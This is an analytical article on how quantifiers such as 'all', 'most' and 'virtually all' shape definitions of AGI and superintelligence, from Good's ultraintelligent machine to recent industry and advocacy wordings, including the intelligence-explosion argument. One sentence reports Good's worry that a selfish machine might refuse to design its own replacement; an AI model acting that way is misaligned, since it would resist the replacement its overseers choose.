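# Quantifier wording in definitions of superintelligence and AGI

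## The definitions and the parts they are made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people. A chess program doesn't qualify, however strong it is, because it does only one thing. Superintelligence is AI that goes far beyond human ability across a similarly broad range of work. Researchers and companies often use both terms but have never agreed on a definition of either. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its briefing *AGI* that the usual standard for AGI is a system that matches or exceeds humans on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks".

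Quantifiers such as "all", "most", "virtually all" and "the vast majority of" specify how many or how much of something a claim covers. Logicians treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), "all A are B" is true when every member of A also belongs to B, and "most A are B" is true when more As are B than are not. In a definition of AGI, A is the set of tasks the author has in mind and B is the set of tasks at which the machine beats people. The choice between "all" and "most" then determines how many tasks a machine may fail and still count as AGI.

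Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they mean different things by the term. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point but add that people with similar training, at the same organisation and looking at the same data, also often reach very different conclusions.

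### Six wordings, 1965 to 2025

The oldest well-known wording, the statistician I. J. Good's description of an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), predates both terms. Mark Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard academic definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quoted that definition in its weekly discussions of the book.

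The three later wordings come from organisations or their staff. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter, its mission document. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a series of levels for Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The "Competent AGI" level corresponds to many earlier ideas of AGI, and the top level is superintelligence. The most recent wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the nonprofit's 2025 call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

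The wording of each definition has four parts: a quantifier, a task domain, a reference group and a margin. The quantifier ranges over the tasks in the task domain. The reference group is the humans the machine has to match or beat, and the margin is how far it has to beat them.

| Source | Term | Wording | Quantifier | Task domain | Reference group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | all | intellectual activities | any man, however clever | far surpass |
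| Gubrud, 1997 | AGI | "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence | essentially any | phases of industrial or military operations | the human brain | none: "rival or surpass" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" | virtually all | domains of interest | humans | greatly exceeds |
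| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | most | economically valuable work | humans | outperform |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Competent AGI | "at least at the 50th percentile for skilled adult humans on most cognitive tasks" | most (elsewhere "wide range") | cognitive, or non-physical, tasks | the median skilled adult | none: "at least" |
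| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Artificial superintelligence | "outperforms 100% of humans" | as for Competent AGI | as for Competent AGI | every human | outperform |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superintelligence | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | essentially all | cognitive tasks | all humans | significantly outperform |

The 2025 Statement uses "all" twice, as part of the quantifier in "essentially all cognitive tasks" and to describe the reference group in "all humans". Good's "any man however clever" also describes the reference group. Popular explanations often drop the quantifier. Bloomberg Law's article on the Statement, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), explained superintelligence as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". That phrase gives a margin and a reference group, but not the number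 of tasks on which the AI must outperform humans.

Definitions also differ in how precisely they specify the reference group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) includes precision about the human comparison among its criteria for scoring AGI definitions. Definitions based on psychological tests score high on this criterion because they name the "well-educated adult" and compare the machine with population norms, whereas OpenAI's and Bostrom's definitions refer only to "humans".

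Some definitions include conditions that fall outside the four parts. OpenAI's requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and Gubrud's requires that they can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. A machine that did most of the world's paid work better than people, but only under constant human direction, would meet OpenAI's conditions on quantifier, domain, reference group and margin but fail the definition because it would not be highly autonomous.

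### The covered share

Leaving those extra conditions aside, the definitions have a common form. List the tasks in the task domain and give each task *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, a number for how much that task counts. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. Then pick out the tasks on which the machine beats the reference group by the margin, and add up their weights:

*C* = Σ *w*ᵢ, over every task *i* on which the machine beats the reference group by the margin

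Where a definition asks only for parity, as "at least at the 50th percentile" does, "beats by the margin" means "does at least as well as". The result, *C*, is the covered share. A machine meets the definition when its covered share reaches the threshold, and the quantifier sets the threshold:

- "All" needs *C* = 1.
- "Virtually all", "essentially all" and "essentially any" need *C* to reach some value near 1, which the definitions leave unstated.
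- "Most" needs *C* to be more than one half.
- "A wide range" states no fraction.

With equal weights, this is the same as the logicians' count. Each of the *n* tasks weighs 1/*n*, so *C* is more than one half exactly when the tasks on which the machine beats people outnumber the rest.

"Most" means more than one half by default, but ordinary speech does not always follow this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers*, the word often seems to mean something like "a large majority", and the threshold may vary with context. A reader who takes OpenAI's "most" to mean 80 per cent is therefore not misusing English. More than one half is the weakest reading, so an author who wants a higher bar would have to give the number.

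The weights given to tasks matter as much as the threshold, and none of the six wordings specifies them. Tasks could be weighted equally, by the hours people spend on them, or by the wages paid for them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes an AGI score with explicit weights. The score covers ten domains, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage, each weighted at 10 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of many possible configurations. Their score gives partial credit within a domain, whereas the covered share counts each task in full or not at all.

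Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally. A system that scores 90 per cent on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage gets nine points out of a hundred from those two domains, the same as a system that scores 90 per cent on knowledge and zero on speed. Reynolds argues that the memory failure is worse than slowness, because a system that can retain nothing new from one session to the next lacks something essential to general intelligence.

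The weights given to domains can change whether a machine meets a definition that requires "most" of them. Suppose a machine beats the reference group in seven of ten domains and fails in long-term memory storage and two others. With equal weights, its covered share is 0.7, which counts as "most". If long-term memory storage instead has a weight of 0.4 and the other nine domains split the remaining 0.6 evenly, each of the seven winning domains counts for about 0.067. The covered share falls to about 0.47, and the same machine no longer meets "most".

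Tasks with a weight of zero are a smaller problem. Weighting tasks by wages, for example, gives unpaid tasks a weight of zero, so a machine can fail at every one of them while *C* stays at 1. A threshold of 1 therefore matches the word "all" only if every task in the domain has a weight above zero.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a broader objection to the whole approach. It argues that no canonical distribution of tasks exists, that nobody has agreed on how to add abilities together, and that "human" is ill-defined as a standard of comparison. On this view, "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. The objection is correct about the inputs. Two people who fill in different task lists will compute different covered shares for the same machine, and they cannot use the formula to decide whose list is right. They can still use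 it to find which input they disagree about, and the logical relations between the quantifiers hold for any list.

### Which quantifier implies which

If the task domain, weights, reference group and margin stay fixed, "all" implies "virtually all", which implies "most". A machine with a covered share of 1 has reached whatever threshold "virtually all" stands for, and that threshold is near 1, so it is above the one half that "most" must exceed. The reverse implications don't hold. A covered share of 0.6 is enough for "most" but too little for "virtually all", and 0.99 may be enough for "virtually all" but is too little for "all". A forecaster who keeps the other parts fixed therefore cannot consistently think "all" more likely than "most" by any given date.

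Inferring "most" from "all" requires a domain with at least one task. In modern logic, "all A are B" is true when there are no As, but "most A are B" is false, because zero is not more than half of zero. Aristotle avoided the problem by taking "all" to imply that at least one A exists. The covered share also avoids it, because the weights of an empty list cannot sum to 1.

"A wide range" does not fit into this chain, because it neither implies "most" nor follows from it. If the task domain holds a hundred thousand equally weighted tasks, a machine that beats people at five thousand very different ones surely covers a wide range of them, but its covered share is only 0.05. A machine can also cover most of the domain without covering a wide range, because a few similar tasks with heavy weights can be enough to bring the covered share above one half.

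All of this assumes that only the quantifier changes. In the published definitions the other parts change too, sometimes enough to reverse the order. For example, a machine that exactly equals human workers at every job could meet Gubrud's definition, even though his "essentially any" is a much stronger quantifier than OpenAI's "most". Gubrud asks only that the machine be usable where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed and that it "rival or surpass" the brain. OpenAI requires a machine that outperforms humans, and this one does so at no job, so its covered share under OpenAI's definition is 0.

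Two definitions that look almost identical give different results for the same machine. Sarma and colleagues describe their definition of AGI as similar to OpenAI's, and both include the phrase "most economically valuable work". But theirs requires performance "at or above human level", so the machine's covered share is 1 under their definition.

Changing the reference group can have just as large an effect. Morris and colleagues use the same quantifier and task domain for all their levels of general AI but raise the human percentile at each level. A machine at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on every cognitive task has a covered share of 1 for Competent AGI but 0 for superintelligence, because some people do each task better.

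Two definitions can cover different sets of tasks without either set containing the other. Good's definition covers intellectual activities, and a machine could far surpass everyone at all of those but be unable to do physical work. Whether it would also do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires, depends on how much of that work is physical and on whether anyone has built the robots that such a machine could presumably design. Meeting the "all" in Good's definition therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the "most" in OpenAI's.

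Definitions that share a quantifier can still set very different standards. METR first reports the common definition of AGI, which is human level or better across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. For the rest of its briefing, it reserves "AGI" for AI that can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. A machine that matched an average office worker at every part of the job might well meet the common definition but would fail METR's.

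## "All the intellectual activities": Good's ultraintelligent machine

In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued from this definition in the next sentence that, because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people do. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

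Gizmodo called the passage "a simple and elegant proof". Part of it is a proof. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. The machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. So it can design a better machine than any human can.
5. Humans designed the machine.
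6. So it can design a machine better than itself.
7. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on, which is the explosion.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by logic alone. If every A is B, and *d* is an A, then *d* is B. The inference doesn't depend on how the machine works or what machine design involves.

Good left step 5 unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers made it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that beats every human designer can improve on anything humans could design, including itself if humans designed it. Strictly, the machine would have to beat the whole team that built it, but Good's phrase "any man however clever" refers to individuals.

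Step 7 does not follow from the definition. The definition compares machines only with humans, so it guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine can improve on human designs, but not on machine designs. The second machine, designed by the first, may also be ultraintelligent and able to design better machines than any human could, yet still be unable to design one better than itself. Good's "all" therefore guarantees only one round of improvement, and the explosion needs a further premise about machines improving on machines.

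### Weaker quantifiers

If Good had written "virtually all" instead of "all", his definition would not imply that the machine far surpasses every human at designing machines, even though design is an intellectual activity. A machine could win at 999 of a thousand equally weighted activities and lose only at machine design. Most people would accept that share as "virtually all", but the machine could not take the first step towards an intelligence explosion. If Good had written "most", the machine could lose at 499 of the thousand, which could include design and every skill a designer draws on, such as mathematics and programming.

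The inference would hold again if design had enough weight. If design has weight *w*, a machine that fails at it has a covered share of at most 1 − *w*, so a threshold rules out that failure only if it is higher than 1 − *w*. For a threshold of 0.99, design must have more than 1 per cent of the total weight. "Most" requires a covered share above one half, so design would need at least half the weight, which would be a strange way to describe intellectual activity in general.

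A machine that outperforms people at 99 per cent of intellectual activities is 99 per cent likely to outperform them at machine design only if design is no more likely than any other activity to be among the exceptions. Designing a machine more capable than any that exists is very hard and takes long projects, so it may be one of the last activities at which machines overtake people. On the other hand, developers have an incentive to automate their own work early. The estimate therefore depends much more on facts about design than on the quantifier.

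An author who wants a weaker quantifier can add the missing premise by writing "most intellectual activities, including the design of machines". Steps 3 to 6 then still follow, but only because design is named separately. The argument would be just as valid if "most" were replaced with "a few".

### Superiority at design is enough

Superiority at all intellectual activities is sufficient for the argument but not necessary. Steps 3 to 6 depend only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that far surpassed everyone at this could design a machine better than itself even if it couldn't follow a joke or argue a court case.

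Good had already made the argument twice without the word "all". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, required only a machine that is "good enough", which people could then put to work "designing an even better machine". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the process in stages. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A small further percentage increase in cost would bring it to the level of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead.

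Later writers mostly start from design or research ability as well. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel say that one absolute prerequisite for an explosion is an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon begin their feedback loop with an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. When such an AI improves itself, it also improves the ability it will use for the next improvement. These writers do not need Good's universal claim because they name the relevant ability directly.

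The argument may not even require AI that is better than humans at design. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* starts from AI that only equals humans at AI research and development. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one, so a developer who had automated one researcher could run many copies in parallel, and their number would make up for the lack of any advantage in skill. The article cites an estimate that the step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI would then take less than a year.

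Chalmers restates the argument in more detail and drops the universal claim. He first assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, comparable across systems. He defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as far beyond that. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He adds the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build successors.

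AI+ need not surpass humans at every activity, so Chalmers cannot follow Good in deriving its superiority at design from the definition. He needs a substantive premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers allows that this could be false, since more intelligent systems might not be better designers. But if the thesis is true, it also justifies step 7, because it applies to every generation of machines and not just to the first one's advantage over humans.

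Chalmers then shows that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. He replaces intelligence with a capacity *G*, such as programming ability. Suppose that people can create a system with δ times their own *G*, where δ is greater than 1, and that a system's ability to create systems with *G* rises at least in proportion to its own *G*. The *n*th generation then has at least δⁿ times human *G*. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, *G* reaches a hundred times the human level by the 49th generation.

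An explosion in programming ability might not matter much by itself. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, *H*, that people care about, such as the ability to do science. He assumes that a high enough level of *G* will bring any given level of *H* with it. He thinks it is an open question whether real capacities go together in this way, since a machine's programming ability might improve enormously while its ability to solve scientific or social problems did not. As a fallback, he suggests that *G* could instead go along with the ability to create systems that have *H*, so a machine that was excellent at design but poor at science might still build another that was good at science.

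Good does not need this assumption for the first machine, because "all" already covers science and every other intellectual activity. Inventing is one of these activities, so a machine that surpasses everyone at all of them can take over every kind of invention. This is why Good could add that the ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. If a machine excels only at designing machines, people still have to invent medicines until it designs another machine that can. The first round of improvement therefore still follows if "design" replaces "all", but the claim about the last invention then needs something like Chalmers's assumption about *H*.

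No choice of quantifier can show that the gains will stay large. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Generations could go on improving for ever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that shrinking increases reach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument defines each step as a gain of at least some fixed size. This answers the formal objection, but a critic can still deny that every generation will achieve a gain of that size.

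Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, does deny it, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so they needed vastly more labour and money. This evidence comes from human researchers, whose abilities were not multiplying with each generation of chips, so it cannot settle what would happen if they were. It does give a reason to doubt that a better designer will always produce a proportionately better design. Thorstad's objection would apply equally to a machine that surpassed humans at everything and to one that surpassed them only at design.

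### One lost task

"All" makes step 3 certain, but it also excludes any machine that doesn't far surpass people at even one intellectual activity. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can "far surpass" a competent adult at it. On a literal reading, then, no machine could be ultraintelligent.

Other exceptions would depend on what machines turn out to be bad at. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 paper suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they could get clues from experiences that cannot be translated into machine language. The editor was thinking of psychical research, the study of claimed powers such as telepathy. If the editor was right, a machine that had transformed physics and medicine would still not be ultraintelligent, because people would be better at investigating telepathy. The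 machine's covered share is below 1 whether the task it fails at counts for half of the task domain or a millionth of it.

This also makes the definition hard to confirm. One clear loss is enough to show that a machine does not meet it, but no finite number of wins can show that it does, because people can always propose an untried activity and keep inventing new games and puzzles. A machine that won at everything on a tester's fixed list would meet the tester's definition, but not necessarily Good's.

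Under Good's definition, a machine becomes ultraintelligent only when it surpasses people at the last remaining activity, and by then it may have been far ahead on the others for a long time. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes that the same is true of human-level AI, which is a lower bar. If "human-level" means at least as good as a human at each mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than humans at many of them, and may seem "very super-human". Similarly, when surveys ask forecasters when machines will be able to do "every task", the date depends on the task that takes machines the longest to master.

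The explosion depends on when machines surpass people at design. That must happen by the time the ultraintelligent machine arrives, and it could happen many years earlier. Anyone using Good's definition as a warning sign could therefore find that the explosion had started while people still outperformed machines at some unrelated task.

Good wrote "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as" to introduce a supposition, as a mathematician would, rather than to set a test. He chose a case strong enough for the design step to need no further support. He did not claim that a weaker machine would fail to start an explosion, and his papers of 1959 and 1962 show that he thought a weaker one would be enough. Such a stipulation can be useful even if nobody could ever check whether a real machine satisfies it.

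The defence still needs a charitable reading of "all". If "all" includes noughts and crosses, no machine can meet the definition, and Good's argument is valid but never applies to anything. The natural repair is to restrict the definition to activities at which it is possible to far surpass humans. Machine design must then be one of them, so human designers must not already be close to the best possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had brought human intelligence so near an upper limit. The repaired argument therefore depends on a plausible but empirical claim.

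Good also used the term in a forecast. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A forecast needs a way to tell whether it has come true, so the defence that Good was only stipulating a case doesn't work here. This never mattered in practice, because in 2000 no machine was close enough to the definition for anyone to argue about exceptions.

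## "Virtually all" and "essentially all": definitions that allow exceptions

Good's "all" excludes a machine that loses at even one intellectual activity. Most later authors chose quantifiers that allow a few exceptions, such as "essentially any", "practically every" and "virtually all". None of these phrases specifies which exceptions are allowed.

Gubrud comes closest to specifying the exceptions. His 1997 definition requires AI that can take over from people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". *Nanotechnology and International Security* adds that such systems need not be conscious or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application", as long as they can replace human brains in jobs ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

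Gubrud's reason for this standard also shows which exceptions he could accept. He argued that people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine would have none of these limits, and it would be just as dangerous if people still had to write the regimental histories. But if people had to approve each attack, the delay and resistance would return, even though approval is only one phase among hundreds.

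### How Bostrom's definition changed

Bostrom's near-universal quantifier goes back at least to a draft dated 10 December 1997, which defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and named three of the fields (Bostrom, 1997). The published paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), kept this wording. Bostrom later changed "much smarter than" to "greatly outperforms" in *FAQ*, a short online post (Bostrom, 1998), and to "vastly outperforms" in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003).

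Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence* left out the hedge and required superiority in "every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same title used a hedged quantifier again.

| Year | Margin | Quantifier and task domain | Fields named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 and 1998 (paper) | "much smarter" | "practically every field" | scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills |
| 1998 (FAQ) | "greatly outperforms" | "practically every field" | the same three |
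| 2003 | "vastly outperforms" | "practically every field" | the same three |
| 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | "every significant cognitive domain" | none |
| 2014 | "greatly exceeds" | "virtually all domains of interest" | none |

"Practically every" and "virtually all" mean much the same thing, so the loss of the three named fields is a bigger change than it looks. In 2009 Bostrom made the same inference as Good, arguing that superintelligence would be the last invention people ever needed to make because, "by definition", it would be much better at inventing than they are. The inference holds for the 2009 wording if inventing is a significant cognitive domain, which few people would deny. It very nearly holds for the earlier wordings, because they name scientific creativity as one of the fields in which a superintelligence excels. It doesn't hold for the 2014 wording, because inventing could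 be one of the domains that "virtually all" excludes.

Bostrom explains why a superintelligence has to be broad. In 2003 he excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was smart in only one narrow domain. But neither the 1998 nor the 2003 paper explains why he wrote "practically every field" instead of "every field", and the 2009 essay gives no reason for dropping the hedge.

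Bostrom's 1998 discussion of organisations gives some idea of how many exceptions he had in mind. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he denied that they are superintelligences, because they are not "intellects" and because they do much worse than a single human brain in "many fields". He needed "many" because a quantifier like "practically every" allows a few exceptions. Yet he gave only one example, that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Conversation is a social skill, so this one failure would be enough to rule it out if the three named fields are compulsory.

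Bostrom has also used a much weaker quantifier. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes his description of superintelligences as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains", a definition that Bostrom concedes is vague. Wilks says that "many" is needed because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. This is a good reason to require more than one or two domains, but not to require nearly all of them. A machine that excelled in 30 out of 100 general domains would already excel in many.

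AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, an introductory page, makes a similar slip. It quotes the 2014 definition and calls the words "virtually all domains" important, again because of chess programs. It then says the term usually means a system far beyond human intelligence in "most domains". A machine far ahead in 60 of 100 equally weighted domains would fit this second description but not the 2014 definition.

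### Three wordings in one book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe superintelligence in three ways:

- In the introduction, it is AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task".
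- In the first chapter, it exceeds human performance "in all pragmatically important domains in which we operate".
- Their formal definition, also in the first chapter, requires a mind that far outdoes every human at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem". They limit this to problems where there is room to improve substantially on human performance.

They treat intelligence as made up of two kinds of work, prediction (working out what one will observe) and steering (finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome).

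The three wordings would often give the same answer, but they can differ. Suppose a machine far surpasses people at everything of practical importance but loses to them at thousands of parlour games. It satisfies the wording about pragmatically important domains. Whether it exceeds people at "almost every mental task" depends on how many of the listed tasks are parlour games.

### What the hedging words mean

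Linguists call words such as "essentially", "virtually" and "almost" hedges. In *Hedges* (1972), George Lakoff modelled them with fuzzy sets, in which membership in a category is a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. He found that degrees were not enough, because some hedges also change which criteria for membership count. Someone who says "loosely speaking, a whale is a fish" is asking the listener to go by the whale's shape and its life in the sea, and to ignore the features that make it a mammal.

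"Essentially" can also work this way. Someone who calls two contracts essentially the same may be ignoring a hundred differences in phrasing, but would not ignore a difference in price. On this reading, "essentially any phase" allows any number of inessential failures, which fits what Gubrud wrote about irrelevant competences. But people also say "essentially all" when they just mean "nearly all", so the word alone doesn't prove which meaning an author intended.

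"Almost all" normally conveys both that the share is close to all and that it is not quite all. Jerrold Sadock (1981) argued in *Almost* that listeners only infer the second part, because they assume that a speaker who knew that all was true would have said so. Definitions of superintelligence need a reading in which "not quite all" is not part of the meaning. Otherwise, a machine that beat people at every mental task would not count as superintelligent under the wording "almost every mental task", which nobody can have intended.

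Applying "virtually all" also requires a way to measure how close a claim about "all" is to being true. If 990 of 1,000 dots on a screen are red, it is easy to see how close "all the dots are red" is to being true, because every dot counts the same. A survey of what percentage of red dots people would accept as "virtually all" would not carry over to cognitive tasks, which differ enormously in importance and in how much time people spend on them.

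Listeners accept small inaccuracies even in statements without a hedge. Peter Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, pointed out that people can say "the townspeople are asleep" when a few are still awake, if those few don't matter to the conversation. Adding "all" makes listeners much less tolerant of exceptions, so they could object to "all the townspeople are asleep" if the night watchman were awake.

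Lasersohn's point is that speakers use "all" to rule out trivial exceptions. This counts against defending Good's "all" on the grounds that readers should ignore such exceptions, as they do in ordinary talk. "Virtually all" makes the allowance part of the definition, so readers don't have to supply it. The size of the allowance still depends on the purpose, since the watchman is a trivial exception for a visitor who wants a quiet night but not for a burglar.

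### Three readings of the exceptions

"Virtually all" can therefore allow failures in at least three ways. On the *count reading*, a machine may fail any small fraction of the tasks. On the *weight reading*, the tasks it fails must together carry little weight, so 1 − *C* must be small. On the *importance reading*, it may fail any number of tasks as long as none is essential to what the author cares about.

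In a hypothetical example, a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks is weighted by the hours people spend on them, and "virtually all" means at least 99 per cent. The author worries about machines that could outmanoeuvre humanity, so marks the tasks involved in research, planning and persuasion as essential. Three machines each beat the reference group by the required margin at every task except those in the second column.

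| Machine | Fails at | Share of tasks passed | Share of hours passed | Count reading | Weight reading | Importance reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 tasks in teaching young children, which take 5% of all hours | 99.6% | 95% | pass | fail | pass |
| B | 200 obscure word games and puzzles, which take 0.1% of all hours | 80% | 99.9% | fail | pass | pass |
| C | 1 research task, designing experiments, which takes 0.2% of all hours | 99.9% | 99.8% | pass | pass | fail |

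Each machine fails on a different reading, so a machine that passes two readings may still fail the third. The count reading can also be badly misleading about danger. Machine B has by far the most exceptions but can do everything the author fears, while Machine C has only one and still needs people to tell it which experiments to run.

In terms of the covered share, *C*, the count reading is the weight reading with equal weights. No threshold slightly below 1 can express the importance reading, which amounts to giving every inessential task a weight of zero and requiring *C* = 1. The importance reading therefore still means "all", but applied to a shorter list of tasks. Bostrom's 2009 phrase "every significant cognitive domain" makes this restriction explicit.

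The importance reading therefore has the same weakness as Good's definition, because losing at one task disqualifies a machine if that task is on the essential list. An author who chooses this reading has to keep the list short and be sure of every item on it.

### Fields, domains and tasks

The readings also depend on how finely an author divides mental work. Bostrom counts fields or domains, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly count tasks or problems. A machine can surpass people in a field overall and still do worse than them at many tasks within it, so "practically every field" allows exceptions for whole fields and for tasks within the remaining fields.

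These exceptions can add up to more than half of all tasks. Suppose there are 100 fields with 100 tasks each, and a machine counts as better than people in a field if it wins at more than half of that field's tasks. A machine that wins at 51 tasks in each of 95 fields, and at none in the other five, is better than people in "practically every" field, but it wins at only 4,845 of the 10,000 tasks, which is fewer than half.

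A stricter rule for winning a field narrows the gap but does not close it. If winning a field requires winning at 90 of its 100 tasks, a machine that just manages this in 95 fields and wins at nothing in the other five wins at 85.5 per cent of all tasks. Bostrom's requirement of a large margin has a similar effect, since a machine that loses at nearly half of scientists' tasks is unlikely to be vastly better than people at science as a whole.

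This may be why MIRI can write elsewhere that artificial superintelligence substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", although its two leaders wrote "almost every" in their book. The capacities it names are economic, scientific and military. Losing at some board game would not be an exception to a claim that general, because no one would count it as a failure of economic or military capacity.

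Coarse lists can also hide serious failures. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in early 2025 that limitations such as an inability to form new long-term memories had kept the AIs of the time from doing substantial scientific research or replacing very many workers. Long-term memory is only one entry on a list of mental abilities, so its absence would count as a small exception there, even though it would cause failures in almost every entry on a list of jobs.

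### Domains "of interest"

The words "of interest" in Bostrom's 2014 definition also allow exceptions. If a machine fails in some domain, people who consider it superintelligent can argue that the domain is one of the few that "virtually all" leaves out, or that it is not a domain of interest and so the definition doesn't cover it.

Dismissing domains as uninteresting can raise the covered share without any change in the machine. A machine that wins in 90 of 100 equally weighted domains has a covered share of 0.9. If people decide that eight of the ten lost domains are uninteresting, the share becomes 90 out of 92, or about 0.98. If they discard all ten, it becomes 1. Critics can lower the share by discarding domains in which the machine wins.

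Because the 2014 wording covers only domains of interest, any exceptions that "virtually all" allows are in domains that interest somebody, so those failures matter at least a little. The importance reading therefore doesn't fit this wording well unless "essential" means something stronger than "of interest". The count and weight readings fit better.

Bostrom's definition does not specify whose interest counts. An employer might care about the domains that bring in revenue and a mathematician about proofs. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, defines superintelligence by "all relevant or useful domains of interest", which replaces Bostrom's "virtually" with two more words that depend on a point of view. A military planner would surely consider intelligence analysis relevant and useful, but may consider writing lyric poetry neither. Gubrud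 avoided the question by specifying industrial and military operations, which makes his definition narrower but clearer about the work it covers.

Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "pragmatically important domains in which we operate" gives a partial answer, since "we" presumably means people in general. It excludes domains in which only machines operate and anything people do for no practical purpose. People would still disagree about which domains are important. A poet could reasonably call poetry important, and an AI developer whose system writes bad poems would have a motive to disagree.

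People's interests can also change in response to what machines do. People might lose interest in chess because machines always win, which would remove a domain that counted in the machine's favour. A new exception would appear if they came to value hand-written letters because machines can't write convincing ones. An author can prevent such changes only by fixing the list of domains before anyone tests a machine against it, and none of Bostrom's versions includes a list that could be used this way.

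### Noughts and crosses

The best argument for allowing exceptions is that without them a trivial counterexample can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Read literally, Good's definition excludes every possible machine, because no machine can far surpass a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. A definition that nothing can meet is useless for talking about real machines.

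People seem to allow some exceptions when they call a mind generally intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mind is more general when it can predict and steer across a broader array of domains. They suggest that an octopus's brain may be better than a human one at controlling eight arms, but that humans are still obviously more general thinkers. It is hard to see why doing worse at one specialised task should count against a machine's generality when it doesn't count against a human's.

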